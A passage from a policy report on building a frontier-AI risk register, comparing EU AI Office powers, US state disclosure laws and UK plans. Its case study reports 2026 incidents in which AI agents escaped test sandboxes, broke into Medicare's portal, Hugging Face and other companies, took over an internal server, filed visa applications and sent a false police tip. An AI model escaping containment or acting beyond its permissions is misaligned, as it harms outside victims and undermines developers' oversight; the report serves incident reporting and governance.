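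When signatories compile this list, they must take account of past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. If the AI Office published a risk register, signatories would probably have to consider it, even without a new law. No other candidate author already has a comparable way to bring a register into developers' own assessments.

### What a model report contains

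A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that the chapter covers. It includes:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how people use it, including inside the company;
- the systemic risks that the developer found, with its analysis and main uncertainties;
- the results of its evaluations, with samples of the questions and answers;
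- the safeguards and security measures;
- any reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none;
- the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change its mind.

The last item makes the document closer to a safety case than to a register entry, because the developer is defending its decision to release the model. The other items provide much of the evidence that a register's author would want, and far more than developers usually publish. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker.

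The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. A developer acting in good faith that sends an interim version can submit the full report up to 15 working days later. The developer must revise the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. AISI and the American agencies can see a model earlier, but the AI Office could end up with better documents.

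Developers must send the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the NSA's classified tests contributed to an American company's assessment of a model, the company might have to remove the results needed for a cyber entry in the risk register.

### Comparing the reports, and publishing the result

Only the AI Office can compare several developers' model reports, and this comparison would be more useful for an industry-wide register than any single report. Officials could see whether one company had found a hazard that the others missed, or whether two companies had tested for the same risk in ways that gave incompatible scores. They could also recalculate results against a common baseline.

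The AI Act does not oblige anyone to publish a risk register. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but the list identifies the models rather than the dangers. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, imposes a broader duty. It requires a board of national regulators, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, drawing partly on the platforms' own assessments. A similar clause in the AI Act would create something close to a register.

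The Commission could probably publish a combined analysis without that clause. Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code and national security, but officials can draw general conclusions without revealing protected information. They could report, for example, that most developers' tests for loss of control last only a few minutes, if that were true. A statement that "one model" had passed a dangerous threshold would be harder to publish, because experts would quickly guess which one.

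So far the Commission has published work on the duties but not on the reports. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how a signatory should divide responsibility for risk internally, including who owns each risk and who checks the owner's work. It would help a company's compliance department but contains no findings about models.

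### The first four months of enforcement

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's firm represents developers in Europe, so he has seen the process from their side. Officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. They also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports both sets of questions from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge.

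The legal force of the August requests is debatable. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would have to ask a second time before it could fine a company for not replying. The companies replied to the safety questions anyway, and by early November the AI Office was analysing the answers.

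On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about cases in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she admitted that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

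That is a discouraging result for the candidate with the strongest legal powers. The reporting deadlines are short enough. According to the law firm BCLP, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The difficulty seems to have been in combining separate reports into a general account, which is what a register's author would have to do.

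By early December there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation or an alert from the scientific panel. It may be too early to hold this against the AI Office, since it would normally ask for documents before asking for access to a model. Some of this work could also be happening in private.

European officials got access to two leading models, apparently by negotiation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 they had still not tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although AISI had. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models. The American export controls on Mythos 5 followed in June. Bénin Web TV's *L'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's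 GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission waited about three months after launch for access to Mythos 5, but a week for access to GPT-6 Astra. From August it could have demanded access to either model, which may have encouraged the companies to agree. Anthropic may instead have been waiting for the US government.

### Who would do the testing

A right to obtain a model's weights is of little use to the AI Office without staff to examine them. Its two enforcement units had 71 people in summer 2026, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One unit specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and the other deals with regulation and compliance, so many of the 71 are probably not testers. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A member of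 the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act has called for more than 200 across the two units much sooner.

The Commission can answer that it does not need to employ every tester. It can hire independent experts from a standing list or through ordinary procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly as testers. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and include Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report. The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, to help with testing.

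This would work well for a single evaluation. A contractor with a proven set of cyber tests could run them on a new model within weeks, with deeper access than AISI normally gets. But Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The Commission's own rules may exclude some of them, because when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. People often learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that build them, so this rule may count against the most experienced candidates.

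Contractors are less suited to maintaining a register, because the people who do it have to remember how last year's test worked, notice when a developer has changed its method, and decide which hazard to examine next. Like the American nuclear regulator, the AI Office would need permanent staff who could check companies' analyses against their own.

### A strong legal position with gaps in coverage

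The AI Office has stronger standing than any other candidate. Its powers come from a statute that the American companies accept as a condition of selling in Europe, and the Code already directs signatories to use the Office's information.

The AI Office's independence is less certain. The European Commission's organisation chart puts units for AI safety and regulation in the same office as units that promote research and innovation. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promotion and regulation. There is no evidence that the AI Office has suppressed anything, but a separate duty to publish would make suppression harder.

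The link to enforcement could also make developers less frank. Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is a sensible rule for a regulator, but it gives companies some reason to understate hazards. The fines for misleading answers discourage this, though they work best on facts that someone else can check.

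The AI Office, like the other candidates, most lacks access to models that companies use only internally. The Act's duties depend mainly on a model reaching the European market, so a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California would generally escape them. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) points out that the Act also leaves military and national security AI largely unregulated. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers. One of them could tell officials about a model that the company had never mentioned, but the officials might have no legal right to test it.

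## Whether compulsory disclosure by developers could supply a register

A government that wanted to write a register could order developers to share what they know about their models. Three American states have passed laws that do this. These laws require less detail than the EU's model reports, but they cover models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU AI Act generally doesn't.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

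California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports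 that only a handful of models exceed it so far, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
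- send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need only cover basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives incident reports |
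| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
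| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, starting in 2028 |
| State's first annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois also delays its framework requirement until 2028. Its main innovation is the audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. California and New York both considered audits and dropped them. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. New York's final text also omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

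### Narrow definitions of risk and incident

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

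Under the second of these, an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition if a hacker directs the model through it step by step, because the hacker is supervising the model. Governments worry about such an attack as much as about a model attacking the grid unprompted, and a register would need to cover both.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt or killed as a result. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most near misses would therefore go unreported.

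SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, has called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law so that developers also monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

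### What the states do with the reports

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report from 1 January 2027, containing "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the legislature and the governor, but the law does not expressly require publication. From the same date, the attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

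The first edition may contain very little. Few events would meet the definition of an incident, and with so few developers, the office would have to remove most details to hide which company was involved. An official statement that no reportable incident occurred in 2026 could also mislead readers who followed that year's news.

The summaries of internal-use risk would be more useful for a register, because outsiders have little other information about models that companies use only internally. But SB 53 does not require the office to review these summaries or include them in its annual report. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. Officials may pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. California could therefore collect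 some of the best information any government has on internal deployment without reviewing or publishing it.

New York and Illinois have given their offices more freedom. New York's office can share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. It can also write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states' annual reports must also include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. An ambitious official could use that clause to publish a list of hazards, with general findings drawn from developers' disclosures. Developers pay the running costs in both states, so the offices could hire people to do this work.

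A future federal law could stop some of these reports from reaching the states. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of the state's, if the state has approved the federal rule. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California and Illinois would not.

### The federal rule that never took effect

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, which never took effect. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

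A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

President Biden's AI order had called for these reports, but President Trump revoked it and the bureau never made the rule final.

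The power to ask questions was the most valuable part of that proposal for writing a register. The state laws fix in advance what a developer must send, whereas federal officials could have changed their questions as models changed, or asked every developer about a hazard that only one had mentioned. They would also have learned of some models before training began. However, the Defense Production Act restricts what officials can do with confidential business information, so the answers would have suited an internal register better than a public one.

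### Britain's plans for incident reporting

British law places no comparable duty on AI developers. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced work on reporting AI incidents and near misses, which could lead to a duty under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to strengthen the cyber security of essential services. It covers the operators of those services, larger data centres, IT service providers and critical suppliers. These organisations would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a full report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).

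By autumn 2026 the Bill had reached report stage in the House of Lords, one of its final stages, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so any reporting duty is unlikely to take effect soon.

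Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the October announcement because it contained no timetable and no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services. She is right that officials would then not know what happens inside AI companies. But a register would need reports from victims as well as developers, because victims know things that a developer doesn't, such as how the attacker got in and how long the service was down.

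Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thinks a Bill limited to 12 infrastructure sectors leaves out too much of the economy. The government has so far rejected a single regulator.

### Which fields the disclosures would fill

If all three state laws were fully in force and one office received everything developers must publish or report under them, that office could fill in parts of a register entry.

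| Field | What the laws would supply | What would stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Weapons, unsupervised cyber-attacks and crimes, and loss of control | Attacks that a person directs; manipulation; harms below the 50-person and $1 billion limits |
| Path to harm | A short description of each reported incident; whatever a developer chooses to explain in its framework | The steps between a model's ability and a disaster |
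| Models concerned | The name and release date of each released model | The names of internal models, unless the developer includes them in its summaries |
| Capability evidence | Summaries of the developer's assessments and their results | The tools, attempts and computing power behind each result |
| Safeguards | The developer's approach in its framework; in Illinois, an auditor's view of whether it followed that framework | How often testers got past the safeguards |
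| Exposure | Intended uses, restrictions and supported languages | Who uses the model, how many have tried to misuse it, and how well likely targets are defended |
| Likelihood | Nothing, unless the developer's own assessment includes an estimate | A probability |
| Impact | The harm from any reported incident | The likely harm from events that have not happened |
| Confidence | How far outside evaluators took part | How uncertain the developer is, and who disagrees |
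| Date | Release dates; quarterly updates on internal use | When the developer ran each test |

The state laws would help most with the fields on models, capability and safeguards, where a government author depends most on developers. They would add little information on likelihood or impact. British incident reports, if they covered AI, could supply some of the missing information on impact and on how well organisations defend themselves.

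A state could easily close two of the gaps by requiring developers to name the models in their internal-use summaries and to date their tests, which would take them almost no extra work. The likelihood field is much harder to fill, because developers often have no estimate to disclose.

### Thresholds that developers choose

A government body would have to do a lot of work even on the register fields that the disclosure laws fill. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds itself. If one company says that its model has crossed its threshold for cyber-attacks and a competitor says that its model has not, the models may have different capabilities, or the companies may only have set different thresholds.

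The penalties could encourage vague frameworks. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has some reason to promise only what it is sure to do. It can also weaken the framework after a worrying test result, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A register's author could at least see from the published changes when a company had relaxed its rules.

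The Illinois audits would not solve this problem. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, but need not assess whether the thresholds are sensible. That is reasonable for a compliance audit. A public body would have to set common thresholds itself, or publish its own scale and place each company's results on it.

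### Making test results comparable

Developers can also report the same ability in very different ways. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 25% of attempts. One developer gives it a single attempt per network and reports a success rate of 25%. Another developer has an equally capable model, allows ten attempts and counts the network as broken if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will report:

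1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Both figures are honest, but a register that printed them side by side would be badly wrong about which model was more dangerous.

Illinois requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. An official could then collect hundreds of results automatically, but software can't correct for differences in method that developers haven't recorded. The format would be more useful if it required them to state the model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts, the computing power per attempt and whether the safeguards were on. Having every developer also run the same small set of tests would be better still, though the tests would soon become too easy for new models and officials would have to keep replacing them.

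California could start without a new law, because the Office of Emergency Services decides how developers submit their internal-use summaries. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Other governments could easily copy a well-designed form.

### Weak tests and missing results

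A low test score may mean that a model is safe or that its developer didn't test it very hard. The state laws set no minimum effort for testing. A developer must say how far outside evaluators took part, but could lawfully answer that none did. The Illinois auditors can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes and other materials they reasonably need, though the company can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law does not explicitly give the auditors a right to test the models.

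The best remedy for weak tests is for someone else to repeat some of them. A public body with AISI's skills could choose a few results from each developer every year and try to get a higher score. Developers would have a reason to test properly, since a large gap between the two scores would be embarrassing. Checking a sample would also take far fewer staff than testing every model from scratch.

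All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that omitted an alarming test might well break this rule, but officials would have to know that the test existed to enforce it. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although they must normally describe what they removed and why.

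Whistleblowers are probably the best source of information about missing results. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not protect reports of dangers that involve no violation.

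The state fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill has the same limits. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. American companies might worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about the state fines, but only if the omission were discovered.

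### Hazards that nobody looked for

None of these remedies produces evidence about a hazard that a developer has never examined. The duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk applies only if the developer has made one. A developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages that risk, so ignoring the subject altogether would break the law. But it could examine only the same few familiar dangers each quarter and report on them truthfully.

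Developers may investigate some risks and not others. This is harder to prevent than dishonesty, because they may not realise that they are missing anything. It could also be deliberate, because a company that must disclose bad results has a reason not to run the tests. Chemical companies had the same reason before the EU's REACH regulation.

A government could remove that incentive by listing the hazards that every developer must test for, as the EU's Code of Practice does with its four risks. A register would help, because each new entry could become a question for every developer. The register should also record "not tested" as a separate answer. If five developers had tested for a hazard and three had not, readers would see how widely it had been tested for, which no single developer's report could show.

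Near-miss reports could add hazards that nobody had listed. They would work best if developers could report an odd event without first deciding whether it met a legal definition. The existing thresholds are useful for deciding when to impose fines, but a register needs a much lower one. It also needs some protection for companies that report early and turn out to have been careless. Without that protection, their lawyers will probably advise them to report as little as possible.

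### Registries and clearing houses

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) recommends national registries in which developers of frontier models would record each model's size and architecture, and the data and computing power used to train it. The government would enforce this mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models. Such a registry would list models rather than hazards, but it would supply much of the "models concerned" field in a risk register.

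Enforcing registration through customers is clever because it doesn't depend on large fines, but it would put little pressure on a company that kept its best model to itself. Developers would need a separate duty to register internal models, perhaps at the start of training, as the 2024 federal rule would in effect have required.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearing house that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass the important reports to those who could respond. For example, if a developer found that its model could attack a common type of industrial equipment, it would tell the clearing house, which could alert the manufacturer and the cyber security agencies before criminals had access to a similar model. The manufacturer and agencies could then explain how much damage such an attack might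 do, the information that developers' disclosures most obviously lack.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to governments. Wider sharing would let more people spot mistakes, but most of them could not safely receive the full details of a dangerous test. Developers would have to prepare different versions of each report for different readers, and whoever writes the register would need the most complete one.

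All of these schemes depend on recipients who can judge the disclosures. The American states have given that job to two emergency agencies and a financial regulator, none of which has a record of testing AI models. Their staff could log a report and check that it was on time, but they would struggle to tell whether a reassuring test result meant that the model was safe or that the test was weak. New York's office could at least send its reports to the federal testing centre at NIST, because the RAISE Act lets it share both kinds with other government bodies.

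## How much earlier developers know: the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Enough dates have come out to check the assumption behind disclosure laws that a developer learns of a danger before anyone else and that the hard part is getting it to disclose what it knows. The developers usually held the evidence first, but they often hadn't looked at it. In one case the victim knew about the attack, and had reported it to law enforcement, before the developer realised that its own agents were responsible.

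### Five incidents and their dates

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

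In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve the test. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, left a test environment with internet access that it should not have had. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. The same fault at Irregular affected Google. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems with passwords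 it had guessed or found online.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a later case, not involving hacking, in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

The table also takes dates from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The Medicare breach was in the news by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

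| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 August | 10 September, from OpenAI | By 24 September | ACS; TechRadar; Health Tech World |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI; The Record |
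| Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic's account mentions no notice | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Google says it notified authorities but gives no date | 18 September | Business Standard; The Business Times |
| Claude model, visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October, from Anthropic | 9 October | Curi and colleagues |

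### Where the time went

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took 84 days to report the Medicare breach. OpenAI seems not to have known about it for the first 54 of those days. The company found it in August, during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, and then took another 30 days to report it. It attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

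The government then added its own delay. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The agency that runs the portal took five days to confirm the flaw, and nine days passed before anyone told the prime minister's office or Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute, which would be an obvious author for an Australian register, heard 93 days after the event, and OpenAI's silence accounts for about a third of that time.

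The other cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic missed its earliest incident for about three months but published six days after finding it. Google did not know about its incidents for two to three months, until Irregular told it. Google then decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), so the press did not report the story until about seven weeks later. Google may have been right about its legal duties, and it made sure the three companies knew. But anyone compiling a register from public sources in August would have recorded no such incident at Google. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, KQED, a Californian broadcaster, warned that silence from the other developers proved little. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Google confirmed its own in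 September.

Of these incidents, the Hugging Face breach least fits the usual assumption that developers know first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the agents' hacking spree only after the FBI had heard about the breach.

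OpenAI had several clues, however. Around 26 May, staff saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a run of the same cyber test, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They shut it down and restarted the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It is hard to say when a company "knows" something if one team has seen an odd event but the people in charge of incidents have not understood it. A law requiring developers to report what they knew might have produced no reports in May.

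Anthropic's explanation is that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It began a search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That first search covered only cyber evaluations, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

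OpenAI's public account of one incident led a competitor to find three more in its own files within days. The most useful lesson for a register's author is probably that a government body could prompt such searches deliberately, by describing a hazard and asking every developer to look for it.

Sometimes the developer doesn't hold the evidence either. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. Whoever runs the test and reads the records seems to know first, and that is usually, but not necessarily, the developer.

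Compulsory reporting would reduce only part of the delay. It might have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI spent investigating the Medicare breach, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before that. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that compulsory reporting helps close the knowledge gap between companies and governments. After the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional", though they named no penalty. The force is still working out a reporting process, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

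OpenAI's reporting policy, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The delay is reasonable because the victim needs time to fix the flaw, but it means the incidents with real victims, which a register most needs, may be published last.

### How fast an entry ages

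A register also goes out of date while its author is writing it. Researchers often measure an AI model's ability by the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Ofcom took 13 months to turn its draft register into a final one. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(13/4.7), or about 6.8, in 13 months. If the best models could do a one-hour cyber task when a government body drafted an entry, they could do a task of nearly seven hours by the time it was published.

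The result depends heavily on the doubling time, so the table also gives a slower and a faster rate for comparison.

| Time since the evidence was current | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months (AISI) | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (quarterly updates) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 months (yearly updates) | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |
| 13 months (Ofcom's production time) | 3.1 times | 6.8 times | 20 times |

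The evidence in each edition ages during production and then until the next edition replaces it. If an edition takes 13 months to prepare and a new one appears every year, its evidence is 25 months old just before it is replaced. At AISI's rate, models can by then do tasks about 40 times longer than when the evidence was gathered. With two months of preparation and quarterly updates, the tasks would be at most slightly more than twice as long.

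By comparison, the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email correspond to growth of about 1.5 times. The comparison is rough because an incident report differs from a capability test. Still, a register on Ofcom's timetable would probably be delayed more by its own procedures than by a developer reporting as late as OpenAI did.

These figures are not forecasts. By May 2026 the leading models were ahead of AISI's trend, so the factor of 6.8 may be too low. This is getting harder to check because AISI's shorter cyber tasks are now too easy for the best models. The trend could also slow down. The formula assumes smooth progress, but developers release models in steps, so an entry could be accurate for two months and then be out of date a day after a new release.

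A task that is 6.8 times longer does not mean 6.8 times the risk, because the other inputs to a risk estimate don't double every few months. The parts of a register entry also go out of date at different rates. The description of a hazard may stay accurate for years, and the path to harm for nearly as long, but the capability evidence needs constant review.

### Notice before a model first runs

Most schemes for showing models to a government set their deadlines relative to the release date. Such deadlines would have been useless in several of these cases. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Medicare agent was also internal, as was one of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July disclosure.

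A duty to give notice before internal deployment would do better, but even that might come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the earliest attempt in OpenAI's timeline to get around the network controls happened in a training run on 8 May. The duty would have to begin when a developer first gives a model tools, such as the ability to run code, in training or testing.

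The notice could be short, giving the model's name, its tools, the safeguards the developer has switched off and a person to call. Officials could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from it, since OpenAI didn't predict it either. But when Hugging Face reported an AI agent of unknown origin, officials would have had a list of the companies running powerful agents without the usual safeguards. A few phone calls might have identified the source before 20 July.

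Developers could fairly object that they run too many tests to file a form for each. Filing one notice per model, and updating it when the model's safeguards or network access change, seems manageable for an industry with so few companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. As of early December, neither company seems to have said publicly who chooses the evaluators, what they can see, or whether they may talk to a government.

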